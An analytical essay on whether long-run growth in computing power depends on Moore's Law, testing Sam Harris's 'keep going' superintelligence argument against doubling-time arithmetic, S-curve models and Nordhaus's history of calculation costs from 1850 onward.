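# Would computing power keep multiplying without Moore's Law?

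## The claim that any steady progress is enough

In *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, a talk at the TEDSummit conference in June 2016, the neuroscientist and author Sam Harris argued that people will eventually build machines more intelligent than themselves, whether or not Moore's Law continues (Harris, 2016). Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. It is the best-known explanation of why computers have become so much faster and cheaper since the 1960s. Harris argued that the outcome does not depend on any particular rate of progress: "We just need to keep going."

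Harris was speaking of hardware and software together. A narrower question about hardware is whether large long-run gains in computing power depend on Moore's Law, or whether slower progress would also produce them given enough decades.

Harris bases the argument on three premises. The first is that intelligence is a matter of information processing in physical systems, as the brain demonstrates. The second is that people will keep improving their machines, because intelligence is so valuable that they will always want more. The third is that humans are not near the peak of possible intelligence, so machines have room to surpass them. Davey (2016) wrote in *Sam Harris TED Talk*, a summary for the Future of Life Institute, that anyone who accepts these premises must recognise that superintelligent AI is inevitable.

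To support the premise about continued improvement, Harris describes two doors. Behind one, hardware and software stop improving for good, which Harris thinks only a disaster on the scale of a nuclear war or an asteroid impact could cause. Behind the other, machines improve every year until they overtake their makers, and the rate of progress affects only when that happens. Some AI researchers had tried to reassure people by saying that such machines were 50 or 100 years away. Harris replied that a distant date does not show that the machines will not come, and that 50 years may be too little time to learn how to build them safely.

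A similar statement appears in *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of superintelligence. The concerns described on that page "do not depend on whether progress is fast or slow", and it takes no firm view on whether AI will level off along the way.

### Three separate claims

People who say that computing can do without Moore's Law may mean any of three things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

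The most modest claim is that computing will keep improving after Moore's Law ends. This is a forecast about engineering, and even very small improvements would make it true.

The stronger claim that slow improvement still multiplies computing power greatly over decades depends on how slow the improvement is. If the speed that a dollar buys rises by 1 percent a year, it is only about 1.6 times higher after 50 years.

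The most ambitious claim is that the gain will be enough for some stated purpose, such as running a machine with the abilities of a human researcher. Anyone who makes it needs an estimate of how much computing the purpose takes, and a reason to think that computing is what has been lacking. Harris gives part of such a reason. He says electronic circuits run about a million times faster than biochemical ones, so a machine no cleverer than a team of university researchers would do 20,000 years of their work in a week. *It's not Intelligence*, a reply on the philosophy blog Conscious Entities, accepts that computers keep getting faster at arithmetic but denies that this settles anything about inventiveness or agency. Its example is the office computer, which has become vastly more powerful over twenty years while its users still wait for it. This is weak evidence about AI, since office software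 was never meant to think. But the post is right that multiplying computing power does not by itself multiply ability. That objection does not apply to the two claims about computing power itself, which can be tested directly against the history of computers.

### Terms and units

A transistor is an electrical switch with no moving parts. In the usual type, a metal electrode called the gate controls the current through a channel of silicon, as the physicist Richard Jones explains in Soft Machines' *Moore's Law, past and future*. A chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon that carries many transistors and the wiring between them.

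One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine does each second. Machines generally do more operations per second when they use fewer binary digits, or bits, for each number, which makes the numbers less precise. A fair comparison across years therefore holds the precision fixed. Most AI now runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel. A popular estimate of their progress, known as Huang's law, compares older GPUs working on 16-bit numbers with newer ones working on 4-bit numbers. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) criticises Huang's law for this change in precision. The rate of progress under Huang's law is nearly double the one the paper finds.

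Price-performance is the computing speed that one inflation-adjusted dollar buys. A doubling time is the number of years a quantity takes to double at its current rate of growth. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, or about 3.3 doublings. Growing by an order of magnitude takes between six and seven years if the doubling time is two years, and about 33 years if it is ten.

### What Moore wrote

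Gordon Moore was head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor when he made the forecast now called Moore's Law. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) begins with cost. For simple circuits, a packaged piece of silicon costs about the same however many components it holds, so adding components lowers the average cost of each. But a more crowded chip is more likely to contain a defect that ruins it. As components are added, the cost per component therefore falls to a minimum and then rises.

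Moore put that number at 50 in 1965. He expected it to reach about 1,000 in 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much to make. The number had roughly doubled every year, and he saw no reason for that to stop for at least ten years, which would bring it to 65,000 in 1975. Sixteen yearly doublings from a single component in 1959 give 65,536. Moore was extrapolating from only five data points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, and he called the longer-term rate "a bit more uncertain".

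Ten years later Moore, by then at Intel, broke the growth down by source. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) attributed a factor of about 20 to larger chips and a factor of about 32 to finer lines and spacing. Together these account for a 640-fold increase, while yearly doubling since 1959 implied one of about 65,000. Moore attributed the remaining factor of 100 to better circuit and device design. He expected chips to keep getting larger and lines finer, but thought design could add little more, perhaps another factor of four. He therefore forecast that growth would slow to a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade, which is where the familiar two-year figure comes from.

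Historians disagree about how accurate these forecasts were. Mollick (2006), in a history of the law, calls the 1965 prediction quite accurate. Tuomi, in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, calls it wrong. The chip that Moore used in 1975 to confirm it was a memory device with 16,384 bits, well short of the predicted 65,000 components, and Intel soon stopped making it. Tuomi also points out that Moore had switched from describing the chips with the cheapest components to describing the most complex chips anyone could make.

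The two-year version has been more accurate. Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) finds that transistor counts have doubled about every two years for more than half a century. Tuomi objects that the growth was irregular, with doubling times on Intel's processors ranging from 22 to 54 months in different periods. But the average matters more for a question about decades, and Tuomi's own first and last figures, 2,250 transistors in 1971 and 42 million in 2000, give an average of one doubling about every two years.

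### How the name spread

Carver Mead of the California Institute of Technology coined the name "Moore's Law" in the mid-1970s. Mollick traces its popularity to two 1977 articles by Robert Noyce, who had founded Intel with Moore. Noyce reprinted Moore's graph but left out the qualification that it showed only chips close to the limit of what was possible. Moore had left the years 1965 to 1968 empty because no product came near that limit. Noyce's label made the graph seem to cover chips in general, and the trend looked smoother and more universal than it had been.

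Later writers applied the name "Moore's Law" to speed instead of transistor counts. The most quoted version has computers doubling in performance every 18 months, a figure that Moore said he never gave. In a passage in The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore*, he attributes it to an Intel colleague, Dave House, who reasoned that chips had twice as many transistors every two years and that the transistors were also getting faster. Writers then applied the name to cost as well. Tuomi distinguishes the claims that a chip's processing power doubles every 18 months, that a whole computer's does, and that the price of computing power halves in the same time. Each needs an assumption that Moore's count of components did not. The claim about whole computers, for instance, also depends on memory, other hardware and software, which may not improve as fast as the processor.

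By the 1990s, the name "Moore's Law" had lost most of its meaning. In *Lithography and the future of Moore's law*, Moore (1995) remarked that the name was being used for almost anything in the semiconductor industry that makes a straight line on a logarithmic graph. Some uses go beyond the industry. *122 Years of Moore's Law* (2021), a post on the investor's blog steve.blog, applies the name to a chart of 120 years of computing, about half of which passed before anyone had made a chip.

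This looseness explains much of the disagreement over whether Moore's Law has ended, because someone who means transistors and someone who means computing power can give opposite answers and both be right. Jones, on Soft Machines, thinks the law has ended for transistors, because their shrinking has slowed markedly since 2020. He finds it arguable whether the law has ended for computing power, since specialised designs, better software and new ways of packaging chips together still bring gains.

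### Four quantities that grow at different rates

It is easy to confuse four quantities that go by the same name: the number of transistors on a chip, the speed of a chip, the speed that a dollar buys, and total computing power, which is the combined speed of all installed chips.

Transistor count, chip speed, price and total computing power can each change while another stays the same. Intel's 486 processor ran at 20 million instructions per second in 1989, and an improved model ran at 41 million by 1991, but Mollick notes that the two had the same number of transistors. If a faster chip also costs more, its buyer gains less than the increase in speed suggests. Total computing power can also double without any technical progress if buyers install twice as many of the same chips.

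Recent AI figures show how wide the gaps can be. Del Sozzo and colleagues measured Nvidia's datacenter GPUs from the mid-2000s to 2025, and the research group Epoch AI estimates the computing capacity of AI chips from all the major designers.

| Quantity | Example | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | Chips since 1970 | About 2 years | Our World in Data |
| Speed per chip | Nvidia datacenter GPUs, 16-bit arithmetic | 1.43 years | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
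| Speed per dollar | The same GPUs at their launch prices | About 2 years | Calculated from Del Sozzo and colleagues |
| Total computing power | AI chips since 2022 | About 7 months | Calculated from Epoch AI |

The figure for speed per dollar accounts for rising prices. Speed per chip doubled every 1.43 years, but launch prices doubled about every five years, cancelling more than a quarter of the growth. Total computing power grew far faster, by about 3.3 times a year, mostly because companies bought many more chips. Growth from buying more chips can change quickly. According to Epoch AI, the capacity that companies add each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but only about 2.5 times a year from 2024.

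Speed per dollar is the most useful of the four measures for long comparisons, and the cases from the history of computing mainly track it. It applies even to mechanical calculators and vacuum-tube computers, which had no transistors to count but did have a speed and a price. It also separates better technology from bigger budgets. Total computing power rises whenever spending does, and speed per chip rises when manufacturers sell larger, more expensive chips, but speed per dollar rises only if the same money buys more speed.

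Rated speed per dollar of launch price has weaknesses as a measure of progress. The launch price includes the maker's profit, so a shortage or a dominant seller can hide technical progress, and it leaves out the cost of electricity. Rated speed overstates what a processor delivers when memory cannot supply data fast enough. On the same Nvidia GPUs, memory size and bandwidth doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. Total computing power may also matter more for what an AI project can actually use, and that depends as much on the budget as on the technology.

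### What "keep going" leaves open

The main objection to Harris is that "keep going" specifies no rate, duration or limit. His two doors leave out the possibility that improvement might continue for ever in smaller and smaller steps, approaching a ceiling without passing it. They also leave out the possibility that it might continue so slowly that the machines he expects are thousands of years away. In both cases progress continues without the catastrophe that Harris thinks it would take to stop it, but does not lead to those machines within any period that people plan for.

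Wanting more progress does not guarantee it either. Harris says that people will keep improving their machines "if we can", and much of the dispute is about whether we can. Jones argues on Soft Machines that the exponential growth of a single technology always runs into physical or economic limits, so continuous progress needs new technologies to take over from old ones. Moore agreed that exponential growth ends, and gave a lecture titled *No Exponential is Forever*. In the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper on the singularity hypothesis, the philosopher David Thorstad cites an estimate that the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Moore's Law held over those years because the industry spent more money and employed more researchers.

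Harris can ignore the rate only because his conclusion has no date. Once he gives one, as he does when he discusses what might happen in 50 years, the doubling time determines how much computing power there will be. Tuomi compares transistor counts that double every year with counts that double every three years. After four decades, it would take about 100 million chips from the slower path to match the number of transistors on one chip from the faster path.

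## How slow doublings add up, and when they do not

Suppose that price-performance doubles every d years. In T years it doubles T/d times, and each doubling multiplies the total by two, so

gain = 2^(T/d)

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Gain in 25 years | Gain in 50 years | Gain in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 41% | 5,793 | 34 million | 1.1 quadrillion |
| 3 years | 26% | 323 | 104,000 | 11 billion |
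| 5 years | 15% | 32 | 1,024 | 1.05 million |
| 10 years | 7% | 5.7 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 20 years | 3.5% | 2.4 | 5.7 | 32 |

The total gain depends only on the ratio of T to d. A thousandfold gain takes about 20 years if the doubling time is two years, 50 years if it is five, and a century if it is ten. A millionfold gain takes about 20 doublings, which is 40 years at the fastest rate in the table and 400 at the slowest. As long as the doubling time stays constant, computing power eventually passes any target, and a slower rate only delays this.

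The gain by a given date, however, is very sensitive to the doubling time d, because d is in the exponent. Making the doubling time twice as long reduces the gain to its square root. Over 50 years, the 18-month version of Moore's Law gives about 320 times as much as the two-year version. The sensitivity is greatest when growth is fast. Adding six months to a two-year doubling time cuts the 50-year gain from 34 million to about 1 million, while adding six months to a ten-year doubling time cuts it only from 32 to 27. Making the doubling time 1 percent longer lowers the gain by a percentage roughly equal to the gain's natural logarithm, which is about 17 percent for the two-year doubling time and 3.5 percent for the ten-year one.

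### Doublings that take longer each time

A constant doubling time is a strong assumption. Suppose instead that the first doubling takes 2 years and each later one takes 10 percent longer than the one before, so the second takes 2.2 years and the third 2.42. The first n doublings then take 20 × (1.1^n − 1) years. Setting this equal to 50 years gives 1.1^n = 3.5, so n is about 13.1 and the gain is about 9,000-fold. By then a doubling takes about seven years. The gain is still large, though steady two-year doublings would have given about 3,700 times as much.

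Growth becomes linear if each doubling takes twice as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 2 years, the next three take 4, 8 and 16, and the first n take 2 × (2^n − 1) years in total. The gain after t years is therefore 1 + t/2, so each year adds half of the original amount. The gain is 26-fold after 50 years and 51-fold after 100.

Harris said that "we don't need exponential progress", and strictly speaking this example supports him, since steady linear growth eventually reaches any target. But at this rate, a millionfold gain would take about two million years.

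Both examples belong to a family of growth paths that Groth, Koch and Steger (2009), in *When economic growth is less than exponential*, proposed as a middle ground between exponential growth and stagnation. The formula is

x(t) = x(0) × (1 + αβt)^(1/β)

where α is the initial growth rate and β, the damping coefficient, controls how quickly growth slows. Each time x doubles, its growth rate falls by a factor of 2^β, so the next doubling takes 2^β times as long. Doublings that lengthen by 10 percent correspond to a β of about 0.14, and doublings that lengthen by 100 percent to a β of 1. At β = 0 the formula gives ordinary exponential growth. For any finite β, x eventually grows past every limit, even though its growth rate falls towards zero. Groth and colleagues therefore object to economists who treat a falling growth rate as a halt.

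They also fitted the formula to income per person in a sample of rich countries after the Second World War. The damping coefficients ranged from 0.17 for the United Kingdom to 1.43 for Germany. With the British figure, each doubling takes about 12 percent longer than the last, and with the German figure, about 2.7 times as long. They found the fit remarkable but did not claim to have ruled out that these economies were instead settling into steady exponential growth.

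Growth without limit can still be too slow to matter. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) includes a curve that rises as the thousandth root of time in its table of growth curves. The curve has no ceiling, but each doubling multiplies the time elapsed by 2^1000, a number with 302 digits.

Doublings can also get shorter. Ord describes a model by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff in which AI researchers run on the chips that they improve. Every doubling of chip speed doubles the researchers' speed, so the doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, and chip speed becomes infinite after four years. Nobody expects that to happen, and Ord points out that the time per round of improvement would have to shrink to zero, whereas developing a successor to today's most advanced method of printing chips could take decades. If each round multiplies computing power by the same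 factor but cannot take less than some minimum time, growth speeds up for a while and then settles into exponential growth at a faster rate.

### Endless progress with a finite total

In all the slowing examples so far, the gain eventually passes any number, but a process can keep improving forever while its total gain stays below a fixed limit. Suppose computing power starts with a doubling time of two years, and its growth rate then falls smoothly, halving every ten years. Computing power never stops growing, but doubling would take four years at the rate reached after one decade, eight years at the rate reached after two, and so on.

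To find the total gain, let g(t) be the growth rate at time t, meaning the yearly increase as a fraction of the current level. A two-year doubling time corresponds to a growth rate of ln 2 / 2, or about 0.35 per year, where ln is the natural logarithm. With the halving included,

g(t) = (ln 2 / 2) × 2^(−t/10)

The logarithm of the gain is the growth rate added up over time, which is the integral of g from 0 to t. The integral of 2^(−s/10) from s = 0 to s = t is (10 / ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−t/10)). Multiplying this by ln 2 / 2 cancels the logarithms and leaves

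ln(gain) = 5 × (1 − 2^(−t/10))

As t increases, 2^(−t/10) shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. The right-hand side therefore keeps rising but stays below 5, so the gain stays below e^5, or about 148. The gain is 12-fold after ten years, 127-fold after 50 and 147.7-fold after 100, and all later progress adds less than half a percent.

In general, if the doubling time starts at d years and the growth rate halves every h years, the total gain cannot exceed e^(h/d). If d is two years, raising h to 20 years raises the limit from 148 to about 22,000, and a limit of a million requires an h of about 28 years. The limit can therefore depend as much on how slowly the growth rate falls as on how high it starts.

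*The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones 2022) derives the same formula for a whole economy. In the simplest version of the model, everyone produces ideas, and the growth rate of knowledge is proportional to the number of people. If the population shrinks by a fixed percentage every year, so does the growth rate, and knowledge approaches a finite limit. If knowledge initially grows by 1 percent a year and the population shrinks by 1 percent a year, income per person never rises above e (about 2.7) times its starting level. If ideas also become harder to find, the limit falls to around 1.6 to 1.9 times.

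If the population stays constant instead, Jones notes, living standards rise without limit, though more and more slowly. For computing, this suggests that if research held steady while problems got harder, each doubling would take longer than the last, whereas if research dwindled, the total number of doublings could be finite. A constant population does not guarantee constant research, however. Groth and colleagues work out the best plan for an economy with a constant population and diminishing returns to knowledge. If the planners value the future even slightly less than the present, the plan ends with everyone in manufacturing, leaving no research and no growth.

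It can be impossible to tell early on whether the doublings will add up to a finite total. Imagine two technologies that both double five times in their first decade and two and a half times in their second. The first continues to double half as many times each decade as in the one before. Its doublings add up to 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + ..., which never exceeds ten, so its gain never exceeds 1,024-fold. (This limit is higher than 148 because the rate drops once a decade instead of falling continuously.) The second doubles 5/3 times in the third decade, 5/4 times in the fourth, and so on. Its doublings add up to 5 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ...), which grows without limit, so its gain does too. The two records are identical after 20 years. After 50 years the gains are about 825-fold and 2,700-fold, a small difference compared with later ones.

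Ord's "boundlessness condition" requires that endless steps add up to an unlimited total. The steps may shrink, but not too fast. Ord warns that a finite stretch of data can't show whether growth will become explosive, because that depends on the entire future curve. For the same reason, past data can't show whether computing power will keep multiplying without limit.

### Growth under a fixed ceiling

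The limit of 148 came from the slowdown itself. A limit may also exist independently of the rate, for example because of the physics of a particular device. The usual model for this is the logistic curve, which Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, write as

x(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − τ)))

K is the ceiling, r is the growth rate far below the ceiling, and τ is the date when the curve reaches half of K. The curve is S-shaped. It starts out almost exponential, is steepest halfway up, and then flattens.

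A technology's ceiling determines its total gain, and its growth rate affects only how soon that gain comes. Suppose a technology grows along a logistic curve from 1 toward a ceiling of 1,000. If it initially doubles every two years, it reaches half the ceiling after about 20 years and takes about 13 years to climb from 10 to 90 percent of it. With an initial doubling time of ten years, these figures become about 100 and 63 years. At either rate, the claim that "any progress is enough" holds for a purpose that needs a 500-fold gain but fails for one that needs a 2,000-fold gain.

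The ceiling is hard to estimate from early data. On a logistic curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached, so at 1 percent of the ceiling it has fallen by only 1 percent. Up to that point, a technology with room for another hundredfold gain looks much like one with room for a billionfold gain.

Forecasters also use S-curves that aren't symmetrical, such as the Gompertz curve, which is typically steepest before it is halfway up. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of the methods, lists the Gompertz and logistic curves as the two most common S-curves. Growth whose rate halves every ten years follows a Gompertz curve. In the example with the limit of 148, the yearly additions keep getting larger for the first 23 years, so progress appears to be accelerating on an ordinary graph, although the growth rate falls from the start.

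| Pattern of growth | 25 years | 50 years | 100 years | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 2 years | 5,793 | 34 million | 1.1 quadrillion | None |
| Each doubling takes 10% longer | 364 | 9,000 | 456,000 | None |
| Each doubling takes twice as long | 13.5 | 26 | 51 | None |
| Growth rate halves every 10 years | 61 | 127 | 147.7 | 148 |
| Ceiling of 1,000, first doubling time 2 years | 853 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
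| Ceiling of 1,000, first doubling time 10 years | 5.6 | 31 | 506 | 1,000 |

Knowing whether a path's growth has a limit is little help in working out which path is ahead at a given date. The straight-line path has no limit, but it takes about 295 years to overtake the path that can never pass 148, so the limited path is the better choice for someone planning for the next 50 years.

### When new technologies replace old ones

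Computing could keep improving after one way of building computers reaches its limit. Ord notes that even the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that every technology follows an S-curve, and he expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019. But he argues that a new technology takes over as each old one nears its limit, so the successive S-curves together form a continuing exponential. By his count, this had already happened at least four times in computing.

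The transistor itself may have advanced in this way. Burg and Ausubel collected the highest transistor density (transistors per square millimetre) that Fairchild and then Intel achieved in each year from 1959 to 2013. They divide the record into six waves. In a typical wave, density rose at least tenfold in about six years and then barely changed for at least three. They link the waves to particular inventions, such as the silicon gate around 1971 and a new kind of ultraviolet laser for printing circuits in the 1990s. Six S-curves fitted the data better than two exponential trends, even after a statistical penalty for the extra complexity. But the data come from only two companies, so some of the flat years may reflect when Intel chose to release new products rather than what engineers could make.

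Over a long period, waves like these look like smooth exponential growth. A tenfold wave every nine years averages one doubling every 2.7 years, close to the 33 months that Burg and Ausubel found when they fitted a plain exponential to the data from 1973 onward. *The real cost of sequencing*, a paper on the computing needs of genetics, likewise describes the long exponential trends in computer hardware as many S-curves added together.

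For the average growth rate to stay constant, new waves of technology have to arrive at regular intervals, and each has to multiply performance by about the same factor. If the intervals lengthen or the factors shrink, the same slowing patterns appear across the series of waves. Suppose the first wave multiplies performance by 10, the second by the square root of 10, the third by the fourth root of 10, and so on. Even if new technologies kept arriving forever, their combined gain would never exceed a factor of 100.

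The gains also have to multiply. A better circuit design is worth more when the transistors are faster, so the two improvements compound. A replacement that starts from scratch adds nothing until it overtakes the older technology, which may keep improving in the meantime.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, prove that growth slows when the supply of new S-curves runs out. They built their model for AI capabilities, but the mathematics is general. They multiply together a fixed number of S-curves with midpoints evenly spaced in time. Before the first midpoint, all the curves are rising and their product grows exponentially. The growth rate drops by a step each time a curve flattens, so with ten curves it is about half its original value once five have flattened. After the last midpoint, the product is already at least a quarter of its final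 value, so it has less than a factor of four left to grow. Ge and colleagues conclude that exponential growth continues only if new breakthroughs keep coming, which past breakthroughs don't guarantee.

In their model, all the curves start rising together, so the slowdown is visible long before the end. But when waves come one after another, as in the Intel data, a three-year pause before the next wave looks just like the start of a permanent halt.

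Kurzweil expects replacements to keep coming because each generation of technology provides tools for making the next, as when engineers use computers to design better computers, and because human ingenuity and changing markets keep producing new options. These are good reasons to expect a thorough search, but better design tools cannot ensure that something better exists, or that it will be ready and affordable when the old technology stalls. His candidates to follow the flat silicon chip include three-dimensional circuits, carbon nanotubes, optical computing and quantum computing. He accepts that matter and energy set a final limit, which he expected computing to approach within a couple of centuries, though not in this century.

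The historical evidence partly supports him. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) reports that S-curves appear mostly in studies of single components or product generations, while whole fields of technology improve exponentially over the long term, each at its own rate. But a field's past growth can't show that it has no ceiling. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the subject, notes that a large S-curve can be broken down into a cascade of smaller ones. The first half of one much larger S-curve would therefore also look like a series of successful replacements.

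### What each version of the claim requires

For computing to keep improving after Moore's Law, its growth rate only has to stay above zero, which it does even on the path that can never pass 148.

Even with unlimited time, continued progress is not always enough to reach a target level of computing power. If the target is not known, the number of doublings must grow without limit, so there can be no ceiling and the growth rate must not fall too fast. If the target is known, there can be a ceiling as long as it is above the target.

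Anyone who claims that slow progress will greatly multiply computing power within some number of decades has to say how slow. A thousandfold gain in 50 years takes ten doublings, so the doubling time has to average five years or less. The doubling time can lengthen along the way, so growth does not have to be exponential. If the first doubling takes two years, ten doublings fit easily within 50 years when each takes 10 percent longer than the last, but they take far longer than 50 years when each takes twice as long as the last.

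Anyone who claims that there will be enough computing power for a particular purpose has to say how many doublings it needs and show that at least that many are still possible. If the claim comes with a date, the doublings also have to arrive by then. If one technology can't supply them all, its replacements have to be ready soon enough that progress doesn't stall for too long.

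## Computing before the microchip, 1850 to 1970

Blaise Pascal built the oldest surviving calculating machine in 1642, more than three centuries before the first chips. Computing progressed little for most of that time, then very quickly from the 1940s. Moore's Law played no part in the slow period or the start of the fast one, so both show how computing progressed without it.

The fullest account of computing before and after the microchip is *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, by the Yale economist Nordhaus (2007). It compares the speed and cost of 253 devices, from pencil and paper to the personal computers of 2006. Over that span, the inflation-adjusted cost of a calculation fell by a factor of about seven trillion.

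### How to compare a clerk with a computer

Nordhaus rates each machine's computing power as a multiple of a person's. A person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply two in 80 seconds has a computing power of 1.

No single test works for both an adding machine and a modern computer, so Nordhaus joined several together. Up to about 1944 he mainly used the time a machine took to add, because nearly all commercial machines did nothing else. To put these machines on the same scale as later ones, he used a formula by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University:

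power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length/2] / [(7 × addition time + multiplication time)/8]

The word length is the number of bits the machine handles at once. The numerator measures the information in each operation, and the denominator is the average time per operation for a machine that does seven additions for every multiplication.

For computers from the Second World War to about 1975, Nordhaus used a formula that Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation published in 1966. It also counts the time taken to get data in and out, and Knight adjusted it to match how fast machines ran real programs. For later computers, Nordhaus used benchmarks, which time a machine on a fixed set of tasks such as compressing files or playing chess. The VAX 11-780, a minicomputer from the late 1970s, links the modern ratings to the older ones. Its conventional rating is one million instructions per second, and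 Nordhaus rates it at about 150 million times hand calculation.

Joining measures this way could let errors build up. To check for this, a colleague timed a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on a Dell computer. The timings implied that the computer was 470 billion times as fast as hand calculation, while the joined scale gave 410 billion. The two figures are close for a scale that covers so many orders of magnitude, although the check tested only arithmetic.

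The early data are a bigger problem. Nordhaus and an assistant found performance figures for 32 technologies from before 1940, but he considers both the price and performance data reasonably reliable for only 12. Estimates for the same machine can differ by a factor of three. He thinks all the data from before 1945 could contain large errors.

### Ninety years of mechanical calculators

The first calculator to sell in any number was the arithmometer, which Thomas de Colmar patented in 1820. It was as big as an upright piano, and its makers had produced only about 500 by 1865. Nordhaus tried a version and gave up after an hour without completing an addition. Practical office machines with keys arrived in the 1880s. In a 1909 demonstration by the manufacturer Burroughs, a clerk took nine minutes to add a long column of figures by hand and a minute and a half by machine.

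Nordhaus estimates that computing improved by around 3 percent a year in this period, roughly as fast as productivity in the whole economy. At that rate, a doubling takes 23 years. He estimates that the calculators of the 1920s and 1930s were perhaps ten times as capable as a skilled clerk. A tenfold gain over 90 years is about 2.6 percent a year, or one doubling every 27 years.

Even these figures may be too high for price-performance. The typical machine of 1900 to 1939 was 18 times as fast as hand calculation but reduced the cost of each calculation only fivefold. Most of that saving came from the switch from pencil to machine. Costs fell by 3.8 percent a year up to the late nineteenth century and by 1.1 percent a year after it. When Nordhaus fitted a trend to all his devices, he found that costs before 1945 fell by only 0.6 percent a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from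 no change. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus 2002), an earlier version of the study with 187 devices, estimates that price-performance worsened by 1.5 percent a year between 1850 and 1940, though that figure is also indistinguishable from zero.

Progress was slow partly because every machine needed an operator. The 2002 paper lists both the Burroughs Model 9 of 1905 and the Marchant Model M of 1935 at about one addition every three seconds. The purchase price accounts for only about 7 percent of the Marchant's cost per calculation, so a cheaper machine would have saved its owner very little. Most of the rest must be the operator's wages, which rose over the period.

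Total computing power grew much faster than price-performance because businesses bought many more machines. Manufacturers had made about 1,500 calculating devices by 1890 and 910,000 by 1920. Nordhaus estimates that the computing power available per hour worked in the United States rose about a thousandfold between 1900 and the middle of the century. Some of this growth probably came from the first electronic computers, but computing power clearly expanded a lot despite slow technical progress.

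### Relays, vacuum tubes and transistors

The most likely date of the break is 1944, according to Nordhaus's statistical test, although the years on either side are also possible. Engineers were replacing wheels and gears with electrical switches. The first were relays, in which an electromagnet moves a metal contact. Vacuum tubes, which have no moving parts and switch a current inside an evacuated glass bulb, came next, followed by transistors. Until the 1960s, computer makers wired transistors together one at a time.

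The table compares hand calculation in 1890 with some of the machines that Nordhaus lists. The figures for calculations per dollar are adjusted for inflation and include running costs.

| Year | Machine | Technology | Speed (by hand = 1) | Calculations per dollar (by hand = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1905 | Burroughs Model 9 | Mechanical | 7 | 4.5 |
| 1935 | Marchant Model M | Mechanical | 5 | 1.8 |
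| 1944 | Harvard Mark I | Relays | 89 | 1.1 |
| 1946 | ENIAC | Vacuum tubes | 40,000 | 250 |
| 1951 | Univac I | Vacuum tubes | 143,000 | 650 |
| 1956 | IBM 704 | Vacuum tubes | 2.6 million | 5,300 |
| 1960 | Digital PDP-1 | Transistors | 1.9 million | 66,000 |
| 1964 | CDC 6600 | Transistors | 950 million | 630,000 |

The Marchant's low score shows how much the early figures depend on the method used to calculate them. The Marchant added as fast as the Burroughs and multiplied five times as fast, but its rating is based only on addition, while the Burroughs's rating uses Moravec's formula. If both ratings used that formula, the Marchant would score somewhat higher than the Burroughs.

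Calculations per dollar jumped in the 1940s by more than any change of formula could explain. The Harvard Mark I was much faster than any desk calculator but so expensive that its calculations cost about as much as a clerk's in 1890. Two years later, ENIAC gave about 230 times as many calculations per dollar. The Mark I did about three additions a second, while ENIAC did 5,000 because ENIAC's switches had no moving parts. Without any chips, price-performance rose another 2,500-fold in the 18 years from ENIAC to the CDC 6600, doubling every 1.6 years.

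Comparisons between single machines can mislead, however. The IBM 1130, a small computer from 1965, gave only about a fiftieth as many calculations per dollar as the CDC 6600. Nordhaus's trends, fitted to all the devices, are a better guide. His rates are logarithmic, so the doubling time is ln 2 divided by the rate. The cost of a calculation fell by 37 percent a year from 1945 to 1980, so price-performance doubled every 1.9 years. After 1980 the cost fell by 64 percent a year, and price-performance doubled every 1.1 years. He also gives rates for shorter periods, which separate the years before chips from the years after.

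| Period | Fall in cost per year (logarithmic rate) | Doubling time | Gain over the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1850–1945 | 0.6% | 115 years | 1.8-fold |
| 1945–1955 | 45.1% | 1.5 years | 91-fold |
| 1955–1965 | 42.5% | 1.6 years | 70-fold |
| 1965–1975 | 36.3% | 1.9 years | 38-fold |
| 1975–1985 | 21.6% | 3.2 years | 9-fold |
| 1985–1995 | 74.3% | 0.9 years | 1,700-fold |
| 1995–2006 | 60.8% | 1.1 years | 800-fold |

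When Moore published his forecast in 1965, the cost per component was still lowest at about 50 components per chip, so chips can have contributed little to the gains of the previous 20 years. Price-performance was nevertheless already growing faster than the two-year doubling that people associate with Moore's Law. It rose about 6,400-fold over those 20 years, whereas doubling every two years would have given 1,024-fold.

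Other measures give slower growth. Nordhaus reports that early studies of mainframe computers, with data from about 1953, found prices falling by 15 to 30 percent a year, a doubling time of roughly two to four and a half years. These studies estimated a computer's quality from features such as its memory size, whereas Nordhaus measured how fast it did a set of tasks. Even the slowest of these estimates is about five times the 3 percent a year of the mechanical era.

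The mechanical era gives less reason to think slow progress would be enough. Even if price-performance did improve by 3 percent a year, it grew only about 15-fold in 90 years, and a thousandfold gain would have taken 230 years at that rate. Price-performance improved far more in the first decade of electronic computers than in the previous nine decades.

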